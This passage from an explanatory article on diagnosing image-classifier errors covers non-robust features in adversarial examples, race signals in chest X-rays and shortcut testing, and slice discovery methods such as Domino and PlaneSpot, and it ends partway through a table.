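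A control supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the shifted version but used a robust model to alter the images, which should add little non-robust information about the target class. The new network gave the shifted answer for 65.5% of ordinary images and the correct answer for 5.8%, so it had learned from what the pictures visibly showed.

The result also held on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, where networks trained on random labels scored 55% and those trained on shifted labels scored 44%. Networks of other designs could also learn from the altered images, so the images did not merely store the first network's settings.

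### What a reviewer would find

Suppose a network classifies an altered picture of a dog on a lawn as a frog. A reviewer can't see the alteration that caused the error but can see the lawn. Frogs often appear against green backgrounds, so the reviewer may well blame the lawn.

That explanation could be right for another network. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describes how a moderately accurate network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and therefore call a horse on grass a frog. The reviewer could not tell this error from the first one by looking at the images.

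Painting out the lawn might not distinguish them either, because the edit would also change part of the invisible alteration, a problem similar to the one with the snow photographs. Replacing the lawn with a different patch of lawn would be a better check, because that keeps the visible feature while removing the original fine detail.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. An attribution map or concept list that makes sense to a reviewer may therefore leave out part of what determines the model's answer.

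### Weak visible cues, bugs and borrowed answers

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test and criticise the work. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, independently reproduced the relabelling experiment. Their criticisms concern how to interpret the result.

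In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the alterations might contain traces of visible features. For example, altering an image of a dog towards "plane" might make it very slightly bluer, because planes often appear against the sky. Nobody would notice the change in one picture, but a network could learn the association from thousands. To test this, Goh trained a simple classifier using only provably robust features. It scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images after training on the random-label version, and 6.8%, which is below chance, after training on the shifted version.

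Traces of visible features therefore explain part of the random-label result. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but 88% matches the Restricted ImageNet result. Ilyas and colleagues report a total of 63.3% for CIFAR-10, so visible features may explain a larger share of the result than the comparison suggests. The shifted version is unaffected because its visible features point to the wrong class.

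Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some invisible changes cause errors without containing any useful pattern. Nakkiran made alterations that misled one network but not a group of similar networks, then repeated the shifted-label experiment. The table gives the results for one of the two ways of limiting the size of the change:

| Alterations | New network makes the same error | Correct answers after training on altered images | Shifted answers after training on altered images |
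|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Specific to one network | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The second kind of alteration almost never misled a newly trained network. A new network trained on these altered images learned only from their visible content, so it learned to predict the shifted labels. Nakkiran calls errors caused by such alterations *bugs*, meaning quirks of one trained network that do not reflect anything predictive in the images.

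Nakkiran also produced bugs in a task with only one sensible feature, telling black images from white ones. One in ten training labels was wrong. Once a network had been trained until it memorised nearly all the labels, a tiny alteration to almost any test image would change its answer. A simple classifier could withstand changes 90 times as large. The network was robust after one pass through the data and became fragile later, as it fitted the wrong labels. These errors therefore come from the training, and a reviewer would not find their cause by looking at the images.

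In reply, Ilyas and colleagues said they had not claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They needed only to show that some do, because fixing bugs would not remove those examples. Nakkiran's results support that narrower claim, since standard alterations did teach the new network something about ordinary images, but they give less support to the idea that networks prefer invisible patterns to visible ones. With the other limit on the size of the change, standard alterations produced correct answers 23.7% of the time and shifted answers 40.4% of the time.

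Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the alterations were needed. Wallace briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified, and labelled each one with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels passed on information about the first network, a process called *distillation*.

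Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that this was compatible with their view, because the information could help on ordinary images only if the first network had learned features that work on them. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's network-specific alterations came with labels that matched the first network's answers, yet taught the new network nothing useful. Wallace's experiment still shows that a large set of errors can contain information about a model's features even when every label looks like a mistake. A reviewer reading a hundred of those errors one at a time could easily miss that information.

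Some of a network's errors can come from features and others from bugs. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of each by training four more copies of a network from different random starting points. If an altered image also changes the copies' answers, the alteration probably affected a feature they share; if not, it probably exploited a bug in the original network. A sizeable share of the smallest alterations that caused errors exploited bugs, while larger ones mostly changed shared features.

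Crawford and colleagues also applied small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to altered images. When the images had standard alterations, made with a fairly generous limit, the network still gave the same wrong answer 95.1% of the time. When the alterations were designed to affect only one network, the answer returned to the correct class in 85.7% of cases. Retraining a network and slightly changing its inputs can therefore help distinguish the two kinds of error, although neither test identifies the feature.

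### Different training, different patterns

Correlation with the label is a weak requirement for a feature. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed a stricter one, that a truly useful feature should help under several kinds of training. They built image sets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, both extracted from networks trained on labels. They then trained new networks to predict labels, match different versions of the same picture, fill in hidden parts, or remove added noise. The last three tasks do not use labels. Finally, they used a simple classifier to test what each network had learned.

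For each kind of training, Li and colleagues divided the accuracy by the accuracy with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues had trained networks on both kinds of image set using only labels and found similar plain accuracies, 85.4% for robust features and 87.7% for non-robust ones. Non-robust features extracted from networks trained without labels also transferred poorly to other kinds of training. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning that they are tied to one kind of training.

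The disagreement is partly about what "real" means. Ilyas and colleagues require a feature to predict labels on new images. Li and colleagues also require it to help under other training methods, so a pattern can meet the first standard and fail the second. For error analysis, the main question is whether the model under review uses the pattern. The 2023 results do not show that label-trained networks ignore it, but they do mean that a network trained another way may be a poor tool for finding it.

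### Errors on images nobody altered

The relabelling experiment uses deliberately altered images, so it cannot show how often non-robust features cause ordinary errors. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from medicine by repeating the random-label version on five sets of small medical images. The new networks scored 59% on tissue slides (guessing would give 11%) and 82% on a pneumonia task (guessing would give 50%). Some of this accuracy may come from the traces of visible features that Goh identified.

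Mouton and colleagues also compared standard and robust models on images with added blur, noise, compression and similar changes. The standard model was more accurate on ordinary tissue slides (89% against 76%), but on the degraded slides its accuracy fell to 25%, while the robust model scored 46%. The pattern was similar for retinal scans, though not for pneumonia. The robust model's better score on degraded slides suggests that some of the disease was still detectable, and that the standard model had relied on details the blur removed. A reviewer who found many blurry slides among the errors might instead assume that the blur had hidden the disease. The two models differ in more than the features they use, so this comparison does not isolate the cause.

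*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same problem in unaltered photographs. The paper compares a standard network and a robust one on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The standard network misclassified 11,927 of them, and the robust network classified 2,140 of those correctly. Zhang and colleagues call these 2,140 pictures "jammed" because they believe non-robust features misled the standard network.

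Filtering out fine detail corrected 31.8% of the jammed pictures, or about 680. This evidence that fine detail caused the errors has two weaknesses. The researchers selected pictures that the network had got wrong, so any change could only improve the score. The filter also removes patterns that repeat at intervals of up to four or five pixels, which can include visible texture such as fur. The same filter caused about 4,900 new errors among the 33,071 pictures that both networks had classified correctly, so fine detail evidently helps the standard network far more often than it causes errors.

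When Zhang and colleagues transferred the fine detail from a jammed picture to another picture, the network gave the same wrong answer only 0.17% of the time. The detail seems to cause the error only in combination with the picture it came from. If so, these errors may have no common pattern that a reviewer could find by comparing them.

The set of jammed pictures also changed easily. Cropping 2% from the edges and resizing the picture removed 738 of the 2,140 pictures from the jammed group and added 873 new ones. Networks of different designs usually had less than 15% of their combined jammed pictures in common. Bugs in individual networks explain these results at least as well as predictive features that many networks share. Comparing two standard networks would help show how many of the disagreements are normal variation between models.

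Jammed pictures also occurred in two vision transformers, the type of network used in many current vision systems, making up 3.1% and 3.7% of all pictures. Both are modest image classifiers, and the three 2026 studies did not test large models that handle both images and text. The closest evidence for such models is the earlier finding that invisible compression traces affected recognition in some networks trained on images and captions.

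The cropping result matters to anyone who tests explanations by editing photographs, because painting over a 2% border also corrected some of the jammed pictures. A reviewer who painted out an object near the edge and saw the error disappear could easily blame the object, even though painting over an empty strip of the same size might have had the same effect.

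## Chest X-rays that reveal race: information spread through the whole image

Painting over part of an image can only test causes located in that part. Some information is spread so widely that no single part matters much. The best-studied example is a patient's race, which networks can predict from a chest X-ray even after researchers have removed, filtered or shrunk most of the image.

Interest in the subject grew out of a pattern of errors. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, studied *underdiagnosis*, or falsely reporting that a patient is healthy. Their models made this error more often for patients who were female, younger, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes. The models' only input was the X-ray. A radiologist reading the missed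 cases one at a time would probably have seen no sign of race in them, and so would not have found the pattern.

### Predicting race from X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) asked whether networks could be recognising race from the images themselves. They use "race" to mean patients' self-reported race, treat it as a social category, and point out that genetic variation is greater within races than between them.

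Researchers trained standard image networks to predict whether a patient was Asian, Black or White, using three large collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and a third from Emory University in Atlanta. AUCs ranged from 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection used for training, and from 0.91 to 0.98 on patients from a different collection. Networks trained to tell Black from White patients reached AUCs of 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

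Gichoya and colleagues describe a "widely held, but tacit, belief among radiologists" that identifying race from medical images is almost impossible. They did not test radiologists on the task, so the claim that people can't do it rests on professional opinion.

### Ruling out bodies, diseases and places

The obvious suspects were differences in body and health that go with race. Gichoya and colleagues tested them by predicting race from patients' records, without any images:

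| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index (BMI) | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnostic labels | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

None of these comes close to the image networks' performance. The networks also predicted race well among similar patients, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 within BMI bands and 0.91 to 0.95 among patients whose X-rays showed no disease.

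A low score for a recorded variable doesn't fully rule it out as an explanation, though. BMI is a single number calculated from height and weight, while an X-ray shows how fat, muscle and bone are distributed. Diagnostic labels are coarse too. A network trained on MIMIC-CXR data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75, which fits the argument less well. The paper does not explain the drop, which could have occurred because the training set was smaller or because disease does contribute to the predictions.

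The researchers then altered the images. In some tests they trained a new network on the altered images, which shows whether information about race is still present. In others they gave altered images to a network trained on unaltered ones, which is closer to testing what that network relies on. Several of the figures below come from *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study.

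| Change to the chest X-ray | New network trained on altered images? | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | Yes | 0.94–0.96 |
| Shrunk to 160 × 160 pixels | Yes | Over 0.95 |
| Shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels | Yes | 0.63–0.66 |
| One-ninth of the image removed | Yes | 0.90–0.91 |
| Only one-ninth of the image kept | Yes | 0.60–0.88 |
| Lungs hidden | No | 0.85–0.87 |
| Everything except the lungs hidden | No | 0.68–0.74 |
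| Random noise added | No | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred | No | 0.64–0.72 |
| Regions marked by attribution maps hidden | No | 0.67 or higher |

Removing any single ninth of the image made almost no difference to how well the model predicted race, so a marker in one corner can't be the sole explanation. With only one patch from the top row, the model scored 0.87 or 0.88, nearly as well as with the whole image. It scored lowest, at 0.60, with only the bottom centre patch.

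Networks could also predict race from filtered X-rays. A low-pass filter keeps the coarse structure of an image, such as the outline of the chest, and removes fine detail. A high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks trained on low-pass images predicted race well until the images became very blurred. Networks trained on high-pass images still did well when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray. Networks trained on only a narrow band of fairly fine detail separated White patients from others with an AUC of 0.84. This information survives heavy damage to the image, unlike the non-robust features that tiny alterations can reverse.

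The team found no consistent pattern in the attribution maps, so the maps did not help to locate the information about race. This is unsurprising given how poorly such maps perform on planted signals. Hiding the marked regions lowered the AUC to 0.67, but the researchers report no comparison with hiding areas of the same size elsewhere. Because 0.67 is still above chance, the marked regions did not hold all the information.

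Gichoya and colleagues conclude from these tests, in their abstract, that race detection "is not due to proxies or imaging-related surrogate covariates". They are more cautious in their discussion, where they allow that a combination of several features could be partly responsible.

### Shades of grey and the direction of the beam

Later work found some of those features. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could predict race without an image of the chest. For each of 298,827 frontal X-rays, they counted how many pixels had each shade of grey and discarded the pixels' positions. A model built from decision trees predicted race from these counts with an AUC of 0.77, and a simple neural network reached 0.69.

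This may explain several of the earlier results. The shades are spread over the whole image, so removing a ninth of it changes them little, and even 16 pixels roughly preserve them. They can't be the whole explanation, because 0.77 is well short of 0.97 and because a high-pass filter removes overall brightness. Gichoya and colleagues had also tried the average brightness of different tissues, which gave an AUC of 0.50, so the useful information must be in how the shades are distributed.

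The shades depend on the patient's body, but also on the machine, the exposure and the software that prepares the image, so counting pixels does not show why they differ between groups. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, studied two popular datasets and found that these technical settings influence models trained to predict race. Part of the effect came from biases in the datasets, which suggests that the settings differed on average between patients of different races.

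The view is one such setting. In a posteroanterior view, the beam passes through the patient from back to front, usually with the patient standing. In an anteroposterior view, it passes from front to back, often because the patient is too ill to leave bed. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), citing Lotter, describe the view as a major contributor to race detection in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*. Radiologists can usually tell the two views apart, so this feature is visible, but a reviewer trying to explain a missed diagnosis may not suspect it.

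Lotter also reduced the underdiagnosis bias without using any information about race. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as setting a separate *decision threshold* for each view, which is the score at which a model's output counts as a positive finding.

As an invented example, suppose a model with a single threshold misses disease in 30% of the standing patients who have it and 10% of those in bed. If 80% of the Black patients with disease and 50% of the White patients with disease were standing, the model would miss 26% of the Black patients (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%) and 20% of the White patients. If each view had its own threshold, set so that the model missed 20% of the patients with disease in that view, it would miss 20% of both groups. Race corresponds to snow in the example of photographs from two cameras,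 and the view corresponds to the camera.

Gichoya and colleagues argued in 2022 that all patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert went through the same imaging process, "presumably independently of race". Lotter's results make that assumption unsafe, which weakens the 2022 paper's claim about proxies. The combined prediction that scored 0.65 also did not include technical settings. However, networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location still predicted race well, although one machine can take different views at different exposures. Technical settings account for part of the signal, and nobody has yet identified the source of the rest.

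### Encoded and used

Training a network to predict race shows that the image contains the information, but not that a network trained to find disease picks it up or relies on it. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, replaced its last layer with one that predicts race, and trained only that layer. The AUCs were 0.80 for Asian, 0.84 for White and 0.86 for Black patients. *Reading Race* concludes that disease models are likely to learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions.

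Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, argued that this test can't support the second half of that conclusion. Most of a network turns the image into a list of features, and the last layer weighs and adds them to produce an answer. Suppose there are two features, x₁ and x₂. The disease score is their sum, x₁ + x₂, and their difference, x₁ − x₂, happens to match the patient's race. If the sum and the difference are unrelated across patients, race has no bearing on the disease score. A new last layer can still predict race perfectly by subtracting x₂ from x₁, because the network encodes race even though it doesn't use it to score disease.

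In a different network, the disease score itself might rise or fall with race. That network may well be using race, but a new last layer would predict race equally well, so the test cannot distinguish the two networks. Poor race prediction would be informative, because a model can't use what its features don't encode, but good prediction doesn't show whether the model uses race.

To show how little a high score means, Glocker and colleagues ran the test on four networks, using CheXpert images:

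| Frozen network | Race AUC, White | Race AUC, Asian | Race AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The third network's training included no X-rays, but its features predicted race as well as those of the disease networks. Even the untrained network, which only scrambles the image in a fixed way, did far better than chance. A score of about 0.78 is therefore not evidence that a network learned anything about race from training on disease.

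The researchers also looked for signs that the networks used race information to detect disease. When they trained one network on disease, sex and race together, its race AUC was about 0.17 higher than in the frozen test, but it detected disease no better. In its features, the strongest differences between races lay along different directions from the differences between sick and healthy patients. In the ordinary disease network, plots of the features and outputs showed no obvious grouping by race, but statistical tests found some small links, including one between Black patients and the score for fluid around the lungs.

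Error rates followed a similar pattern. Among CheXpert X-rays that had a finding, the network wrongly labeled 23% of those from Black patients "no finding", compared with 20% of those from White patients. On MIMIC-CXR, the figures were 25% and 19%. Glocker and colleagues then resampled the test sets so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. The gap disappeared on CheXpert and shrank to one percentage point on MIMIC-CXR. As in the matched fracture tests, most of the gap had come from differences between the groups of patients.

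Resampling did not close the gap in detecting fluid around the lungs. On CheXpert, the network detected it in 71% of the affected X-rays of Black patients and 77% of those of White patients before resampling, and in 72% and 78% after. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the network used race, though they warn that their plots could miss weak effects. Wrong labels could also cause the gap, and resampling can't correct them.

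Lotfinia and colleagues have since compared 117 chest X-ray models in each of two hospitals. No model in either hospital showed a statistically significant racial difference in AUC, so the models ranked sick patients above healthy ones about equally well in every group. At a shared threshold, however, false alarm rates differed significantly between groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median difference was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

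The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained networks on racially balanced data, and even when they used a network with random weights. Such a gap can therefore appear without the network learning to recognise race. Race could still be a factor, because the simple classifier on top of each network learned from disease labels and could have picked up differences correlated with race.

### Changing the encoding and watching the errors

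A team at MIT found a more direct link between encoding and errors. According to its summary, republished by Everyday AI (2024), the models best at predicting demographics also had the biggest "fairness gaps", meaning differences in accuracy between groups. This suggests that the encoding may contribute to the errors, but a confounder, such as training data in which race and disease are correlated, could both strengthen the encoding and widen the gap.

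Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, dealt with this problem by changing the encoding deliberately. Their method, ShorT, has four steps:

1. Add a second output to the disease network that predicts the attribute in question, such as age or race.
2. Train many versions of the network. In some, the second output pushes the shared features to encode the attribute more strongly. In others, the researchers reverse the push, so that training removes information about the attribute.
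3. Freeze each version and measure how well a new last layer can predict the attribute.
4. Check whether versions with stronger encoding treat groups less equally.

Each experiment used 125 networks, one for each combination of 25 strengths of push and five random starting points. The researchers take unfairness that rises and falls with the encoding as evidence of a shortcut. They define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. The definition matters for age, which affects the risk of many diseases and so can be a legitimate clue.

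Brown and colleagues first studied age in a model that detects fluid around the lungs. In the original training data, patients with fluid were on average about three years older than those without. The researchers made a second dataset by dropping some older patients without fluid and younger patients with it, which widened the gap to 11 years. In a third they balanced the ages. They also tested race in a model for enlarged hearts and age in a model for skin conditions. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with less fairness:

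| Task and training data | Attribute | Rank correlation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, original data | Age | 0.22 | Yes |
| Fluid, age gap widened | Age | 0.67 | Yes |
| Fluid, ages balanced | Age | −0.12 | No |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 | Yes |
| Acne | Age | 0.18 | No |

The clearest evidence that encoding differs from use comes from networks that encoded age equally well. Brown and colleagues compared networks whose features predicted a patient's age with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of the patient's age among networks trained on balanced data, and by 47% among those trained on the data with the widened gap. Someone who measured only the encoding would have missed this difference.

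The result for race suggests that the enlarged-heart model used race as a shortcut. Some versions with weaker encoding of race were fairer and just as accurate, so the shortcut was not useful. Glocker and colleagues had used the same CheXpert images and found no strong evidence that race was used, but they examined different diagnoses and could not vary the strength of the encoding.

The model may not use age as a shortcut for acne, although there were strong reasons to suspect it. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and its performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age. However, varying the age encoding had no clear effect on this difference. Brown and colleagues suggest other causes, such as poor labels or acne looking different in older patients. The acne result is weak evidence against a shortcut, because its correlation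 of 0.18 (p = 0.07) is close to the 0.22 for fluid (p = 0.02), though only the fluid correlation is statistically significant.

ShorT gives stronger evidence of a cause than any test that only reads information out of a network, because it changes the encoding and measures the effect. Its conclusions apply to a way of training a model rather than to one finished model. It detects a shortcut without measuring its size, and it needs a record of each patient's race or age. Removing information about age from a network may also remove signs of disease that resemble signs of ageing, so the change is less precise than editing one property of an image.

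### Cropping to the lungs

If information about race is spread through the image, removing the parts that doctors don't need might remove some of it. Sutariya and Petersen tried this with networks trained on MIMIC-CXR to detect disease. They compared unaltered X-rays with three treatments: blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them (masking), cropping the image to a rectangle around the lungs, and adjusting local contrast. They then froze each network and trained a new last layer to predict race. They used CheXpert for the external tests.

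| Treatment | Race AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Race AUC, CheXpert | Disease AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Disease AUC, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Local contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Cropping looks like the best compromise. On CheXpert, it lowered the race AUC by 0.03 and barely affected disease detection, while masking lowered both. On MIMIC-CXR, which the network was trained on, neither changed the race AUC much.

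The effect on fairness was smaller still. On CheXpert, cropping reduced the average difference in disease AUC between racial groups from 0.078 to 0.068. Masking reduced the encoding of race more than cropping did, but the difference stayed about the same, at 0.079. On MIMIC-CXR, cropping increased the difference slightly, from 0.033 to 0.035. Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can reduce racial shortcut learning, but their experiment measured how much the networks encoded race and did not test whether the networks used it.

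Sutariya and Petersen's 0.64 and the 0.91 to 0.99 from 2022 measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that race has become hard to detect. Gichoya and colleagues trained every layer of a network to find race, which measures how much information about race an X-ray contains. Sutariya and Petersen trained only the last layer, on features learned for another task, so their result measures how much of that information is easy to read from a disease model.

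The fairer comparison is with the frozen disease network in *Reading Race*, which gave 0.80 to 0.86, but the tests still differ. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal views, kept one image per patient, and sampled their test set to include the same number of cases of each disease from each of four racial groups. Some of these choices remove clues correlated with race. They also didn't test an untrained network. Glocker and colleagues got 0.67 to 0.75 with random weights alone, so a score of 0.64 means little without that baseline.

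### Beer, beans and knees

Some of the unexplained signal for race could still be anatomical. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) wanted to show how easily a network can make surprisingly accurate predictions that make no medical sense, so they chose targets that are hard to attribute to anatomy. They trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, and obtained AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

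Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, attributes such predictions to confounders, including differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. The site can predict diet if habits differ between places. Suppose 60 of 100 patients at one clinic avoid beer, and 30 of 100 at another. A network that could identify only the clinic would predict beer avoidance with an AUC of 0.65.

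Attribution maps would not have revealed the problem. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) reports that the maps for the bean prediction were spurious too. A better check is to test the network at a clinic that contributed no training data, where markers found only at the original clinics are useless. The race networks passed this kind of test, with AUCs of 0.91 or more at other hospitals, so markers specific to one site cannot explain most of their success. Practices that many hospitals share, such as which patients are X-rayed in bed, could still contribute.

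Hill and colleagues also tried to remove the confounders, but had only marginal success because the networks learned other hidden patterns instead. One network could even learn to predict the year of an X-ray. Ruling out a suspected cause by removing it and retraining is therefore risky. Even if the original network depended on the removed feature, the new one may do just as well by finding a substitute.

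## Photographs an object detector missed: grouping errors and naming what they share

The chest X-ray researchers could compare error rates between groups because hospital records listed each patient's race, age and sex. Most collections of photographs have no records of details such as which trains were photographed at night or which giraffes stand behind a fence, so a developer has no groups to compare. *Slice discovery* algorithms try to find the groups automatically. They sort images so that errors with something in common are in the same group, and a person then looks at each group and describes what its members share.

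In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) set two conditions for a useful group. The model must do worse on the group than elsewhere, and the members must share something a person would recognise. A random handful of errors meets only the first condition. The paper gives the example of networks that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Some rely on the chest drain, a tube doctors insert as treatment, so they often miss collapsed lungs in patients without one. A good algorithm would group those X-rays together, and a doctor looking at them would notice that the drains were missing.

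### Barlow, Domino and PlaneSpot

All three algorithms start from an embedding of each image, but they get it from different networks and form the groups in different ways.

*Barlow* is the method that Singla and colleagues used to find the missed purses without buckles. It has five steps:

1. Collect all the images with one label, such as "purse", to study the purses that the model missed. To study false alarms, collect all the images that the model called a purse.
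2. Run them through a separate, adversarially trained network and record the features it computes just before its final answer.
3. Keep the 20 features that are most informative about whether the model under review was wrong.
4. Use them to build a decision tree, at most three questions deep, that separates errors from correct answers. A typical question is whether a feature's value is below 1.38.
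5. Pick out the branches with a high error rate and a large share of the errors. For each feature involved, show a person the images that activate it most, heatmaps of those images, and copies altered to exaggerate the feature.

For example, when the model answered "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, it was wrong 21% of the time. Of those answers, the model got 32% wrong when a feature that seemed to represent a dog collar was weak, and these errors made up 46% of the false alarms for the breed.

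Singla and colleagues used a robust network because people find its features easier to recognise. These features describe the images, but the model under review may not use them. A robust network also depends less on the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied, so Barlow is poorly suited to finding errors that those patterns cause.

*Domino* takes its embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions that places a picture close to text describing it. It then assumes that every image belongs to one of several slices. Each slice has its own region of the embedding space, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of model predictions. For an image with embedding z, true label y and prediction ŷ, the weight of slice j is

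P(slice j) × P(z | slice j) × P(y | slice j)^γ × P(ŷ | slice j)^γ

The algorithm uses these weights to divide the images among the slices, re-estimates each slice from its share of the images, and repeats. This is a *mixture model*, and the number γ controls how much the label and prediction count compared with the image's appearance.

In an invented example, the model has missed the train in a photograph. Two slices are the same size, and every image in them is labeled "train". The model misses 10% of the trains in slice A and 80% of those in slice B. Judging by the embedding alone, the photograph is five times as likely to come from A. With γ = 0, the prediction has no influence and A gets 83% of the weight. With γ = 1, the weights are 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for A and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 for B, so B gets 62%. With γ = 10, Domino's default, B's weight is about 200 million times A's. Differences between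 real embeddings can produce ratios far larger than five, so appearance still matters, but a high γ groups errors together and separates them from similar pictures that the model got right.

Domino also proposes a name for each slice. It averages the embeddings of the slice's images, subtracts the average for the most common class, and picks the closest match from thousands of phrases. For a slice of trains at night, the subtraction should remove most of what the images share with other trains and leave something closer to "night".

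*PlaneSpot* comes from *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022). It uses the activations of the model under review as embeddings, so it needs no second network. Within each class, it compresses each image's activations to two coordinates and adds the model's confidence, multiplied by a small weight, as a third. It then looks for clusters and ranks them by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

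Plumb and colleagues compared the methods on models they had trained to fail on certain kinds of image. To do this, they mislabelled every training image of a given kind, such as pictures with both a square and a circle. They did the same with photographs from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes, using groups such as "zebras" and "elephants with people".

| | Barlow | Domino | PlaneSpot |
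|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the embedding | Separate robust network | CLIP | Model under review |
| Grouping method | Decision tree | Mixture model using embedding, label and prediction | Clusters on a flat map, plus the model's confidence |
| Planted failures found, drawn shapes | 43% | 64% | 88% |
| Planted failures found, photographs | 9% | 38% | 48% |

The scores for photographs are lower even though the researchers relaxed the standard. With drawn shapes, a group counted towards a planted failure only if at least 80% of the group's images belonged to that failure, and such groups together had to contain at least 80% of the failure's images. With photographs, both thresholds were 50%. The methods also did worse when a model had several planted failures, often because they merged two failures into one group. On photographs, they were less likely to find narrow failures such as "elephants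 with people" than broad ones such as "zebras".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 planted problems in photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It found 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first was the name of the planted slice, or a synonym, in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of problem.

### Fifteen people describe what a network missed

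In all these tests, the researchers already knew the right answer, but a developer with a real model has to work it out from a screen of pictures. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people could do this for failures that nobody had planted.

They trained a network to detect objects in COCO photographs and chose five objects to study: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random samples of photographs in which the network had missed the object, for a total of 60 slices. The random samples represent the usual practice of reading through a batch of errors.

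The 15 participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them, and three participants saw each slice. A slice consisted of 20 photographs, with red borders around the ones where the network had missed the object. Participants also saw 40 random photographs of the same object for comparison. They wrote one description of each slice, marked the photographs that fitted it, and rated how hard the description was to write.

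This produced 180 hypotheses of the form "the network does worse on giraffes with zebras". To test one, the researchers used CLIP to find the 80 photographs of the object closest to the description, looked through them and kept up to 40 that fitted. They compared the network's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 photographs closest to a plain prompt such as "a photo of a giraffe". A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower on the photographs that fitted it. The researchers found fewer than 15 suitable photographs for 44 of the hypotheses, which left 136.

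Of those 136, 70 (51%) were correct. The share was 35% for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. The difference from random errors was statistically significant for Domino but not for PlaneSpot.

These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers chose the photographs for the test. CLIP tends to return clear, typical views, which are easier for the network. It found the broccoli in 88% of the photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli", compared with 58% of all the broccoli photographs. Johnson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis in two other ways:

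| How they tested the hypotheses | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
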